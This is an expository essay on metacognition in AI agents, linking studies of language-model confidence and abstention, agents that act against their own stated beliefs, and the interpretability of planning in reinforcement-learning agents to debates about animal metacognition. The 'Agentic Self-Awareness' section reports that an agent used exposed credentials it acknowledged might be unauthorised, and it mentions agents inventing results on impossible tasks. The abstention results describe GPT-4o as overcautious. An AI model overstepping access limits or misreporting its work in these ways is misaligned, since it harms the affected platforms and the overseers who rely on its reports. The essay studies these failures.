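Language models are a better test case, because their confidence does contain information about whether they are right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests whether that confidence also determines when the models decline to answer.

Four models (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B) answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. Kumaran and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave its chosen option, corrected for general overconfidence. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, not answering, and told the models to choose it if no answer seemed clearly correct. They measured confidence before adding this option, so the option could not have influenced the measurement.

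GPT-4o declined 56.6 per cent of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1 per cent, up from 63.7 per cent when it had to answer everything. A rise of 10 percentage points in its first-round confidence lowered the probability of declining in the second round by about 12 points, and at a confidence of 77 per cent it was equally likely to answer or decline. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily relevant information could be found on Wikipedia.

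The other three models showed the same relationship, although the share of questions they declined ranged from 27 to 82 per cent. Kumaran and colleagues also tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but excluded it from the analysis because it declined only 4 per cent. Even for GPT-4o, confidence left much of the decision to decline unexplained. A statistical model based on confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 0 means that it predicts no better than the overall rate of declining.

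A correlation of this kind could arise without confidence causing anything, so Kumaran and colleagues also changed Gemma's activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. They averaged the activations over 25 questions on which Gemma strongly favored an answer over declining, then subtracted the average over 25 questions on which it did so only weakly. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations, a technique called activation steering, should make the model act as if it were more confident, and subtracting it should do the opposite.

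They tested this on 500 other questions:

| Steering | Questions declined | Accuracy on questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% |
| None | 28.2% | not compared here |
| Strongest towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% |

By their analysis, 67 per cent of the effect came from a shift of probability between the answers and the option to decline, and another 26 per cent from a change in how readily the model declined at a given level of confidence.

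The intervention clearly controls whether Gemma answers, but it is less certain that it does so by changing confidence. In this experiment, Gemma always gave the option with the highest probability, so it declined exactly when declining was more probable than its best answer. The steering direction came from the gap between these two probabilities, and the analysis also used changes in that gap to measure confidence. Widening the gap in the answer's favor has to reduce declining, even if the model contains nothing like an estimate of being right. A cleaner test would derive the direction from the first round, when Gemma could not decline, and check whether it still changes how often the model declines in the second.

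In a further experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a given threshold, and varied that threshold from 0 to 100 per cent. The threshold and the confidence from the first round had about the same effect on whether GPT-4o declined. But GPT-4o was overcautious. When its confidence was 80 per cent, it declined half the time at a threshold of only 46 per cent. Gemma almost ignored the original instructions, so Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best. The link between confidence and action can therefore depend on how the request is phrased.

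The models' decisions to decline followed their confidence rather than whether their answers were correct. Information about correctness in Gemma's activations did not improve predictions of when it would decline beyond what the confidence measures provided. One of these measures was a rating that the model stated when shown its own answer. This rating separated right from wrong answers less well than the probabilities did, but it improved predictions of when each of the four models would decline. Kumaran and colleagues consider this consistent with, but not proof of, Fleming and Daw's second-order model, in which choosing and judging rely on partly separate evidence.

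All of these were factual questions, which the models answered with a single number without reasoning first. An agent working through a long task has many more opportunities to act against its own assessment.

### When agents know better than they act

Schmied and colleagues studied one such failure in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025). They gave Gemma 2 language models a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts. To do well, the agent has to try machines it knows little about, but the models settled early on whichever machine had paid best so far.

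To find out whether the models lacked the knowledge or failed to use it, Schmied and colleagues had a model work through a standard formula that gives a bonus to machines that have been tried only a few times. It reasoned correctly in 87 per cent of cases. When its reasoning was correct, it still chose the machine with the best record 58 per cent of the time and the one the formula recommended only 21 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning increased exploration and narrowed the gap between their reasoning and their choices.

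Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, found a similar gap in decisions about when to stop gathering evidence. In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the agent lifts cups until it is ready to name the right one. Before each action, it writes down which answers are still possible. If it has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding the cylinder, it should write "cups 2, 4" and lift one of them. When a correct answer earns 1 and the extra step reduces this by a fifth, lifting a cup first is worth 0.8, while guessing is worth 0.5.

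Sin and colleagues tested three vision-language models on hidden-object games, picture puzzles and simulated kitchen tasks. The models were instructed to answer only once the evidence identified the answer. Depending on the model and the task, they still answered on 3 to 68 per cent of the turns when the evidence was insufficient and they had just listed several possible answers.

Ordinary training doesn't correct this, because a reward for the final answer is the same for a lucky guess as for a justified conclusion. Two standard training methods that used such a reward lowered the models' average accuracy by 1.0 and 5.1 percentage points. Sin and colleagues developed an alternative that uses the training simulator to calculate the exact probability of every answer, given what the agent has seen so far. It scores each action by how likely an ideal decision-maker with these probabilities would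 be to take it. With two cups left, lifting either one gets a score of 0, and naming cup 4 gets −7.42 even if the cylinder is there. The score does not depend on the agent's written list.

After this training, the models answered on only 0.1 to 2.2 per cent of the turns described above, and their accuracy rose by an average of 17.1 percentage points. The detailed results suggest that control had improved far more than monitoring:

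- Over all turns, the trained models' lists of possible answers were not consistently more accurate than before.
- Each step they took brought in about as much evidence as a step by the untrained models.
- The share of attempts in which they answered with sufficient evidence rose from 8 to 51 per cent in the hidden-object games, from 0.4 to 12 per cent in the puzzles and from 36 to 74 per cent in the kitchen tasks.
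- With the same amount of evidence, their answers were no more accurate than before.

Monitoring did change somewhat. In situations that both versions reached, the trained models were less likely to narrow the list to one answer too early. In the tasks most like the cups, Sin and colleagues attribute 53 to 83 per cent of the drop in premature answers to the models acting on their lists, and the rest to changes in the lists.

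They also tried rewarding one of the models only for the accuracy of its list. The model's accuracy in the hidden-object games stayed at about 24.6 per cent, and in the kitchen tasks it fell from 34.0 to 19.7 per cent. At least in this experiment, training an agent to describe its uncertainty correctly did not teach it to act on it.

These results show that the lists and the actions agree more often after training, but not that the lists cause the actions. Training affects both at once, so a model might learn to write cautious lists and to act cautiously without one depending on the other. Researchers could test for causation by editing the list just before the model acts and checking whether the action changes to match.

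Acting on beliefs also helps only as far as the beliefs are right. In the tasks most like the cups, once a trained model's list had narrowed to a single answer, it answered on about 79 per cent of turns, whether or not the evidence was sufficient. The single answer on its final list was correct only 57 per cent of the time.

The trained models also kept taking steps after these had stopped helping. They ended 19 per cent of the hidden-object games without an answer, up from 7 per cent before training, and almost all of the unanswered games after training were Minesweeper. The models had learned to avoid answering too early, but not how to estimate the value of another step. The method also works only for tasks whose rules are known well enough for a simulator to calculate the probabilities.

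For an agent that can affect the outside world, declining to act can matter more than answering well. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) cite OpenAI's investigation of a 2026 attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued. To study the problem under controlled conditions, the researchers made impossible versions of computer tasks that an agent can complete. In one, the agent must recover eleven records when only five ever existed.

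An agent based on GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 such tasks but responded correctly in only 26. A correct response meant formally giving up the task for the right reason without inventing a result, so the difference includes some failures to follow the procedure as well as failures to stop. Chen and colleagues then kept the same model and searched for a better harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts and controls its steps. On the tasks they used for the search, correct responses rose from 45.3 to 93.8 per cent.

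A harness can also make an agent look self-aware when it isn't. In one test, Chen and colleagues had the harness write the notice of giving up whenever the harness detected an obstacle. In a simple count, the agent had 53 correct refusals out of 64, although it had written none of them. Anyone who infers self-assessment from an agent's refusals therefore has to know which component produced them.

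The improvement also didn't carry over reliably to new tasks. On customer-service tasks in a simulated shop, the harness selected only for correct refusals got 8 of 32 impossible tasks right, the same as before. Its success rate on tasks it could have completed fell from 59.4 to 28.1 per cent. A harness selected for both refusing and completing tasks kept that rate at 59.4 per cent and got 10 of the 32 impossible tasks right. With a single attempt per task, the two extra correct refusals could easily be chance.

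## Is scoring one's own candidate actions metacognition?

Experiments can determine whether an agent acts on its scores, but whether those scores assess the agent's own thinking or only its options depends partly on what metacognition is. Researchers who study animals have argued over nearly the same question since the 1990s, and one of the rival explanations modeled the animals as simple reinforcement learners.

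### The argument for yes

The case for calling it metacognition goes like this:

1. Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive processes.
2. Proposing a candidate action is a cognitive process.
3. The critic's score tracks the quality of what this process produces, so scoring is a kind of monitoring.
4. The score influences what the actor proposes next, so it is also a kind of control.

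An agent that runs the full loop of the Metacognitive Actor-Critic would then have metacognition.

The claim about control is true of the loop Schaeffer describes, but not of the agent Schaeffer trained or of most current agents, which draw all their candidates before scoring any. Some definitions of metacognition require such control. In *AI Awareness*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe a self-driving car with a subsystem that supervises its operation and reports errors. They consider this monitoring merely reactive because the car cannot use it to alter its primary processes. Schaeffer's trained agent cannot use its monitoring this way either.

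The claim about quality, that monitoring need not be accurate to count as monitoring, is easier to defend. The critic's error flags were right only about 62 per cent of the time, but Nelson and Narens's students were monitoring their own learning even though they judged it badly.

Proposing an action looks like a cognitive process, though not on every definition. Proust (2019) reports that some researchers count an activity as cognitive only if it has an informational goal, as recalling a name does. A robot that proposes a speed for a bend is pursuing reward, so on this definition, checking the speed would not be metacognition. Schaeffer's test comes closer to meeting the definition, because the agent's action was an answer to a factual question about which side had the higher average.

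Most of the disagreement is about the definition in the first premise. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, argue that one process can monitor and control another without being metacognitive. In human psychology, they write, a metacognitive process must also represent the other process in some way. They give attention as a counterexample. It controls perception, and part of the attention system monitors unattended perceptions and memories for anything relevant. But the system assesses the rustling in the bushes, not the hearing of it, and nobody classes this as metacognition.

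The critic does something similar. Its score of 4.2 for the first speed at the bend contains no information about the process that produced that speed. Carruthers's account of human decisions in *Two Concepts of Metacognition* matches Schaeffer's loop almost step for step. A person mentally rehearses an action and appraises it as unlikely to succeed, and the resulting bad feeling makes the action seem a poor choice. In Carruthers's view, none of this requires a metarepresentation, a representation of another representation.

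Carruthers would rather replace the word "metacognition" in this debate with two terms, "executive" for processes that monitor and control other processes and "metarepresentational" for processes that represent them. The full loop is clearly executive. Whether it is also metarepresentational depends on what Q and V represent.

### Would the critic score a stranger's moves in the same way?

Suppose an engineer feeds the first robot's critic a route proposed by a second robot at the junction. The critic would give the right-hand route a score of 2, just as it would if its own actor had proposed it. On this view, the critic evaluates routes, and it doesn't matter that they usually come from its own agent.

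But Q depends on the agent as well as the route, because it assumes that the agent will follow its own policy afterwards. Suppose a new route leads to a second junction, where a robot can take a ramp, for a return of 15, or wait for a lift, for a return of 5. The new route has a Q of 14 for a robot that takes the ramp 90 per cent of the time, and 7 for one that takes it 20 per cent of the time. Both figures are correct, and they differ only because the robots follow different policies. The first robot's critic would therefore produce an estimate that is wrong for the second robot. V depends on the policy even more directly, because it is an average over the agent's own choices. Even a complete description of the warehouse is therefore not enough to calculate an advantage without the agent's policy.

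This is self-reference, but there isn't much of it. The habits are behavioural, and a critic can learn them from a log of where the robot went and what rewards it got, without any information about how the actor chose. Nothing in the critic marks them as its own habits either. If engineers trained the same network on the second robot's trips, it would learn that robot's Q and V by the same method. Carruthers and Williams allow that someone can think about a mental state without representing it as one, just as a walker can think "that might be dangerous" about a dark shape that she doesn't recognise as a bear. But there has to be a mental state to think about, as there is a bear in front of the walker, and a tendency to wait for lifts is not a thought.

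However, the stranger test, which rules out any process that would work equally well on a stranger, is too strict as it stands. In Fleming and Daw's second-order model, people use the same calculation to judge their own decisions and other people's. Carruthers and Williams think that people know their own minds by applying to themselves the ability they use to understand others. Under the stranger test, human confidence might not count as metacognition.

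A better test is whether the judge estimates something about the decider's internal state. The judge in the second-order model does this when it infers what the decider probably saw, whereas the critic predicts only how much reward the action will bring. The critic would come much closer to metacognition if it received the actor's internal activity as an input and learned to predict when the actor was likely to be wrong.

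### The same dispute about animals

Psychologists have looked for metacognition in animals mainly with opt-out tests. In an early one, J. David Smith and his colleagues trained a dolphin to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle let it avoid the choice. The dolphin used this paddle mostly for tones just below 2,100 hertz, which were the hardest to classify.

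Macaques have done many versions of the opt-out test. The monkey might judge whether a pattern of dots is dense or sparse. It gets food if right and a boring time-out if wrong, while opting out takes it straight to the next trial. Most macaques opt out more often as the patterns get harder. In *The highs and lows of theoretical interpretation in animal-metacognition research*, Smith, Couchman and Beran (2012) ask whether animals, like people, feel uncertain and know when they don't know.

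In 2012, the psychologist Le Pelley showed that a simple reinforcement learner, with no representation of its own uncertainty, can produce such behaviour. Invented numbers show the principle. Let a correct answer be worth 1, a time-out −1.5 and opting out 0. If the learner is right with probability p, its answer is worth, on average,

p − 1.5 × (1 − p)

For an obviously dense pattern with p = 0.95, the expected reward for answering is 0.88, so the learner answers. For a pattern near the boundary with p = 0.55, it is −0.13, so the learner opts out. To make these choices, the learner needs only a set of Q values, the average reward that each response has brought for each kind of pattern. These values depend on the learner's eyesight, because sharper eyes would raise p near the boundary, just as the robot's Q depends on its liking for lifts. The agent's limitations therefore affect its Q values,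 but those values still estimate only reward.

A learner like this needs something in view to attach its values to. Hampton's 2001 experiment with rhesus monkeys removed it. The monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, chose between taking a memory test and declining it for a less attractive but certain reward. Neither the picture nor the test was on the screen when it chose. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they could not avoid, and they declined more often when Hampton had shown them no picture.

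Carruthers has a first-order explanation for memory tests too. The monkey could follow the rule "take the test only if X was on the screen", where X is the content of a memory image. This rule is about the screen, not the monkey's memory. But Carruthers also writes that the image has to be sufficiently vivid, and vividness is a property of the memory, so a defender of animal metacognition can reply that the monkey is sensitive to the strength of its own memory. The remaining dispute is whether being sensitive to something amounts to representing it. For example, a fuse is sensitive to the current that melts it, but few people would say it represents the current.

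Smith, Zakrzewski and Church (2015) criticise the modellers for treating a formal model as proof of a particular explanation. They say the consensus is that some species have a functional counterpart to human metacognition. They are right that a good fit doesn't reveal the mechanism. But if a program that stores only average rewards opts out in the same pattern as a monkey, the pattern alone can't show that the monkey has anything more. Engineers have less need to guess about a machine, because they can inspect what it computes.

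Carruthers and Williams also reject the associative explanation. They accept that monkeys make flexible decisions and suggest that they do so by weighing risk. On their account, a monkey facing a hard pattern anticipates a time-out and prefers to move on. People who do the same tasks say they opted out because they felt uncertain, but Carruthers and Williams consider this weak evidence, since people are poor at identifying what caused their own decisions.

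They find some support in experiments with capuchin monkeys. Unlike macaques, capuchins had not used the opt-out option sensibly, which suggested that they lacked metacognition. Beran and colleagues then raised the number of possible answers from two to six, and the capuchins began to opt out. The greater risk of a wrong answer is enough to explain the change. If a capuchin only mildly dislikes a time-out (−0.5), a guess between two answers is worth +0.25 and a guess among six is worth −0.25. But a capuchin that represented its own uncertainty would have the same reason to change its behaviour. The result mainly shows that an animal's failure to opt out is poor evidence that it lacks metacognition.

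Carruthers and Williams tested their view more directly in a study of people with Nicholson and others. Adults with and without autism did an opt-out task modelled on the monkeys' and a similar task in which they stated their confidence. If both tasks drew on the same self-monitoring, people who were good at one should have been good at the other, but the correlation was close to zero in both groups. Autistic participants opted out as well as the others did but were worse at judging their confidence. Skill at reading other people's minds correlated with better confidence judgements but not with performance at opting out. Carruthers and Williams concede that opting out might rely on a separate kind of metacognition. In that case, though, we could learn little from it about the kind that people express in words.

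The language models that Kumaran and colleagues tested declined questions when their confidence was low. This was in effect an opt-out test, and the same two readings apply. A model that spreads its probability over four answers is uncertain which is correct, but it does not necessarily represent that uncertainty.

### Metacognition without a concept of mind

Proust takes a position between these two camps. She argues that animals and young children can pursue informational goals and reliably monitor their progress without representing their mental states as mental states. She calls this procedural metacognition. Her blog post *How does metacognition work?* presents it as a "vehicle theory", in which features of the mental activity, rather than its subject matter, predict whether it will succeed. For example, a name that comes to mind quickly is more likely to be right.

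For an actor-critic agent, the counterpart would be a signal from the actor's own processing. The spread of the actor's proposals would be a better candidate than Q, which is not such a signal because it depends on the state and the action. If ten proposals for the same bend range from 0.5 to 3 metres per second, that spread reflects the actor's uncertainty about speed rather than a property of the bend. An agent could use the spread to decide whether to keep searching.

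One objection to Proust is that this sort of control occurs throughout cognition and has no special connection with awareness of one's own mind. Requiring an informational goal excludes some cases, but perhaps not enough, since attention also gathers information.

By 2022, Carruthers and Williams were themselves defending a simple kind of metacognition in animals. They distinguished model-based metacognition, which involves at least a simplified model of the thinker's own mind, from model-free metacognition, which represents a mental state or process without such a model. In reinforcement learning, however, "model-free" means that an agent has no model of its environment. MuZero is model-based in the reinforcement-learning sense but has no model of its own mind.

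They found two plausible examples of the model-free kind. The first is curiosity and the signals in a failed memory search, which they think involve a representation with the content *unknown*. The second is the decision to make a mental effort, which depends on a signal of how heavily the thinker's executive resources are engaged. The Metacognitive Actor-Critic has neither, because its critic gives every action a number, however unfamiliar the action, and never outputs "unknown", and the agent doesn't measure its own effort. The metacontroller of Hamrick and colleagues is a closer match because it learned to consult its experts only when the benefit justified the extra computation, although it may have done so without representing how much computing it had done.

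Even curiosity is open to doubt as an example of metacognition. It might simply make investigation attractive and new information rewarding, without the agent representing its own ignorance. Engineers build agents like this by adding a reward bonus for visiting unfamiliar states.

Shea (2012), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, sets a condition that far more systems satisfy. A signal is a metarepresentation if its correctness depends on the content of another representation. A 2014 blog post about the paper, with the same title, explains this with a price tag. Remarking that the tag came from a dot-matrix printer is talking about a representation but not about its content, while "That's less than it was last week" does concern the content.

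Shea applies this to reward prediction errors, such as the δ of −7.4 when the delivery robot turned right. On Shea's account, this signal has two contents. It indicates that the robot's estimate of 9.4 was 7.4 too high, and it instructs the learning system to lower the estimate in proportion to the error.

The signal is about the agent's own estimate, though a sceptic might say that it is only about reward and means "7.4 worse than usual". Suppose an untrained robot wrongly expects 0 from a route that always returns 12. Its first trip produces an error of +12, although the return was exactly what that route usually brings. The error measures how much the robot underestimated the route, not how unusual the return was, and the robot learns by raising its estimate.

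If Shea is right, every ordinary actor-critic agent has metarepresentations, and so do rats and perhaps insects, since prediction errors occur in their brains too. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* notes that such a system needs little, because the signal indicates the inaccuracy of just one estimate of expected reward.

The scores in the Metacognitive Actor-Critic do not meet the same condition. A Q of 2 for turning right is correct if turning right returns 2 on average. The corresponding advantage is correct if turning right returns 7.4 less than the robot's average choice. Both conditions concern the warehouse and the robot's behaviour, not the content of any representation. The agent also uses the advantage to look for a better action, not to correct an estimate. By Shea's standard, then, the ordinary learning signal is metarepresentational, but Schaeffer's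 added use of the critic is not.

*Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, which Shea co-wrote, supports this verdict. It treats control as metacognitive only if it uses metacognitive representations, and gives representations of value as an example of representations that can guide control without being metacognitive. A signal that two incompatible actions are active at once does count as metacognitive. A simple conflict monitor would therefore be metacognitive even though it carries no information about which response is better, while a critic that ranks every response would not.

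None of this shows whether any of these systems is conscious. *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious* (Comstock, 2019) argues against separating metacognition from consciousness, whereas *Metacognition* (Fleming, Dolan and Frith, 2012) treats how the two are related as a research question.

### Five cases

Suppose a thermostat has two sensors, and when their readings differ by more than two degrees, it ignores both and runs on a timer. It monitors its own measurements and changes what it does as a result. Crystal and Foote point out that telling internal physiological states apart is not metacognition, so it is not enough that the measurements are internal. But the thermostat is still a problem for Shea's condition. Its fault signal is correct if the two readings differ by that much, and if the readings represent temperatures, the signal concerns the content of representations.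 Anyone who finds it absurd that a thermostat could meet the condition has to explain why the readings represent nothing, or accept that metarepresentation can be trivial.

A chess program evaluates a move, finds a strong reply, rejects the move and tries another. The argument that scoring one's own candidate actions is metacognition applies to this program at least as well as to the Metacognitive Actor-Critic, since the result for one move directs the search for others. But everything the program computes is about chess. If its scores assume the best play by both sides, they don't even depend on how the program itself tends to play. An argument that counts this as metacognition defines the term too loosely.

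The full Metacognitive Actor-Critic, which compares an action with its own average, differs from the chess program mainly in its dependence on those habits.

An agent takes a larger step toward metacognition when it estimates the error in its own scores, for example by measuring how much several critics disagree. This disagreement is about the agent's estimate, not the action being scored. If it is wide enough to make the score useless, it comes close to representing the action's value as *unknown*. The agent still monitors only part of its own inaccuracy, because its critics can share a mistake.

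The last agent monitors the reliability of its own judgement and exercises control by using its estimated error to plan for longer or ask for help. It still doesn't meet the strictest definition, from O'Neill (2025), in which metacognition means evaluating questions about a model of oneself, such as whether one could perceive a stimulus if it appeared again. To meet it, a robot would need to work out, for instance, whether it would still have preferred the left route if one of its sensors had failed.

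| Case | Does it monitor and control another process? | Does it monitor progress towards an informational goal, as Proust requires? | Does it represent the content of a representation, as in Shea's condition? | Does it answer questions about a model of itself, as O'Neill requires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with two sensors | Yes, if measuring is cognition | No | Yes, if its readings are representations | No |
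| Chess program | Yes | Only if finding a good move is an informational goal | No | No |
| Metacognitive Actor-Critic, full loop | Yes | Only if its action is an answer | Not in its scores, though its learning signal does | No |
| Agent that estimates the error of its scores | It monitors only | It monitors only | Yes, if the estimate tracks its own error | No |
| Agent that acts on that estimate | Yes | Yes, if it seeks information | Yes, on the same condition | Only if it also has a self-model |

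Under Shea's condition, there is a stronger case for calling the thermostat metacognitive than the chess program, so the cases do not form a single scale. Scoring one's own candidate actions is metacognition only in the executive sense, and only if the scores also change what the agent proposes. Carruthers and Williams take from human psychology the requirement that a process be about one's own cognition. This requirement is more useful because it distinguishes an agent that evaluates routes from one that evaluates its own evaluations.

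It can still be hard to tell from behaviour which kind an agent is. Carruthers and Williams argue that monkeys searching for hidden food are asking a question about the world, such as "where is it?", without representing their own ignorance. A robot that calls a human may likewise be reacting only to poor prospects. Two earlier situations would help to tell the difference. With the failing battery, the robot had good grounds for expecting only −20, and in the new warehouse it had hardly any grounds for expecting 18. A robot that reacts to poor prospects will call for help with the failing battery and set off confidently in the new warehouse, while one that responds to the unreliability of its own scores will do the reverse.

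## What the record of candidate actions tells an observer

An agent that scores its candidate actions can keep a candidate record, which lists the actions it considered and the score it gave each one. This record may be useful to an engineer whether or not the scoring counts as metacognition. She may want to predict what the agent will do next, find out why it preferred one action to another, or stop a bad action before it happens. A record that works well for one of these purposes can be nearly useless for another.

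When the delivery robot entered the bend, V was 5.0 and the record looked like this:

| Order | Candidate speed | Q | Advantage | Executed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 metres per second | 4.2 | −0.8 | No |
| 2 | 1.2 metres per second | 6.1 | +1.1 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.9 metres per second | 5.7 | +0.7 | No |

An engineer who reads this record before the robot moves and knows that the robot always executes the highest-scoring candidate can predict its speed exactly, but not where it will go after the bend. Q reduces the rest of the journey to one number, and very different journeys can add up to 6.1.

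She can also see that 1.2 metres per second scored 0.4 points higher than 0.9, but not why. The slower speed might have lost points for taking longer or for holding up another robot.

The advantage of −0.8 marks the first candidate as poor, so a supervisor could have stepped in if the robot had been about to execute it. However, "poor" means only that the critic predicted little reward. If the reward doesn't account for people standing near the bend, a speed that endangers them can still get the highest score.

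### Predicting the next five moves

Agents that search several steps ahead record planned sequences of actions as well as a score for each action. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) measures how much these plans help an observer. It uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes through a small maze onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

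They trained four kinds of agent:

- MuZero, which runs a fixed search procedure in a learned model of the game;
- Thinker, which also has a learned model but works out through training how to use it;
- DRC, a recurrent network that has no such model but solves more puzzles when it has more time to compute;
- IMPALA, an ordinary actor-critic agent that shows no sign of planning.

A separate network, the predictor, then predicted the agent's next five moves, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five moves were right. For MuZero, 40 per cent of predictions were correct when the predictor received only the current position and the move the agent was making. This rose to 87 per cent when it also received the line of play that MuZero's search had visited most. If errors on the five moves were independent, accuracy per move would have risen from 83 to 97 per cent. The gain for Thinker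 was similar.

MuZero searches again before every move and can abandon its plan at any point, so the result also suggests that later searches seldom overturned earlier ones. The winning plan was far more useful for forecasting than the losing ones. When Chung and colleagues gave the predictor MuZero's three most visited lines instead of one, its predictions did not improve.

DRC and IMPALA don't output explicit plans, so the predictor received their internal activations instead. Its accuracy rose moderately for both agents. Since it rose even for IMPALA, which doesn't plan, the gain doesn't show that the activations contain a plan. They may just represent the position in a form that is easier to learn from.

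Chung and colleagues also painted one empty tile blue in each puzzle and had the predictor estimate whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. Plans helped here too, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA did not, probably because the blue tile had no effect on the reward and the networks ignored it. MuZero's plans helped only because Chung and colleagues had trained its model to predict the whole picture, including the blue tile. The original MuZero learns to predict only rewards, policies and values, so an observer who cares about something outside the reward may not find it in the plan.

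An observer can also predict an agent without reading its record, by running a copy of it in a simulator. With a learned simulator, this method predicted the actions and events of DRC and IMPALA better than plans predicted those of MuZero and Thinker. But the simulator was almost perfect, which is unlikely outside a puzzle game. Chung and colleagues therefore made the learned models worse by shrinking the network, replacing a quarter of the agent's moves with doing nothing, or displaying the agent up to one step away from its true position.

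Worse models generally harmed predictions of actions less when the predictions relied on plans than on simulation. Chung and colleagues suggest that a plan can still be a good guide to an agent's moves even if the model behind it is wrong about details of the future, while a simulated agent that meets distorted positions may behave in ways it never would in the real game. For the blue tile, neither method was consistently better. These results come from one game, and the tests with worse models used only one trained agent of each kind per setting.

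### Plans in a network that keeps no record

DRC's behaviour suggested that it planned, but nobody could identify a plan in its activations. Bush, Chung and colleagues used linear probes to look for one in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each of a network's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. Bush and colleagues trained one probe to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. They trained another to make the same kind of prediction about the agent's own steps.

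The probes' simplicity matters because a powerful classifier could work out a good plan from the position by itself. Each probe had only 160 parameters and used the activations for a single square. The same kind of probe did far worse when given the raw board instead, so the network must have worked out most of the plan before the probe read it.

The decoded predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some puzzles, the arrows first followed an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then switched to a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the arrows became steadily more accurate as the network kept computing.

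A probe can find information that a network contains but never uses. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues changed the activations and watched what the agent did. They built puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. Adding the probe's weights for "never" to a square's activations should make the network represent that square as one the agent will never use. They added these weights along the short route, and on the long route they added the weights for the direction of its first step. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they added weights from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

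| Layer of the network | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, untrained probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The controls' success rate was often about 30 per cent but varied hugely between probes, so disturbing the network is sometimes enough to make the agent take the longer route. The trained probes did much better in every layer. This is good evidence that the agent acts on the plans they decode, at least in puzzles specially built with two clear routes.

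Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went on to trace how a network of the same design constructs its plans. Its memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one activation per square. By inspecting every channel, they found 59 that represent paths. A high activation in a "right" channel, for instance, means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds a path in stages:

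1. It activates path channels next to the boxes and targets.
2. Learned weights extend each path square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning.
3. An obstacle produces a negative activation. The same weights carry it back along the path, which erases the dead end and lets another route take over.
4. If a square has competing directions, each suppresses the others until only the strongest is left.

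When Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of puzzles solved dropped by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels caused a drop of 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a drop of 41.3 per cent, so the difference isn't simply due to there being more path channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to change the agent's actions, either by altering path channels or by using probes. For box movements, altering the channels worked 86.3 per cent of the time and using a probe worked 82.5 per cent. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. They conclude that the probes relied partly on channels that correlate with the plan but don't drive it. This can mislead an observer who is looking for the causes of the agent's actions, though it isn't a problem for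 one who only wants to predict them.

The path activations resemble action values, since they carry positive signals back from targets and negative signals back from obstacles. But longer paths don't have weaker activations, even though every step in Sokoban deducts 0.1 points. The network tends to choose shorter paths because their two ends meet sooner, and the path that connects first is usually chosen. In one puzzle with two equally long paths, the network went down first because its weights favour "down" over "right". An observer who assumed that the chosen path had the higher value would often predict the move correctly but explain it wrongly.

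This network is better understood than almost any other of its size, but 21 of its channels still have no clear meaning. Taufeeque and colleagues found the main mechanisms in four more networks with the same design, and Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man. It is not yet known whether ordinary networks in less orderly environments form plans that can be read this way.

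### Scores for actions the agent did not take

To explain why an agent rejected an alternative, an observer needs the alternative's score, and this may be the least reliable number in the record. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained MuZero on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the reward that a sequence of h actions really brought with the reward that MuZero's model predicted for it:

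error = | Σ γᵏ r(t+k) − Σ γᵏ u(t+k) |, summed from k = 0 to h − 1

Here r is the actual reward at each step and u is the predicted reward. For the agent's usual behaviour, the error was close to zero over one or two steps and grew with the number of steps. He et al. also tested every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task and of four actions in the other tasks. The error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take.

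MuZero's learned model is less accurate for unfamiliar actions, but MuZero still works because its policy steers the search towards familiar ones. When He et al. removed that guidance and the search relied on the learned model alone, it failed completely on the landing task and in Breakout.

A wrong score can still be the real reason for a decision. Suppose MuZero rejects a good move because its model wrongly predicts a loss. The record then supports the explanation that MuZero rejected the move because it predicted a loss, but not the false claim that the move loses. To find out whether the move was bad, an engineer has to check it against the game itself.

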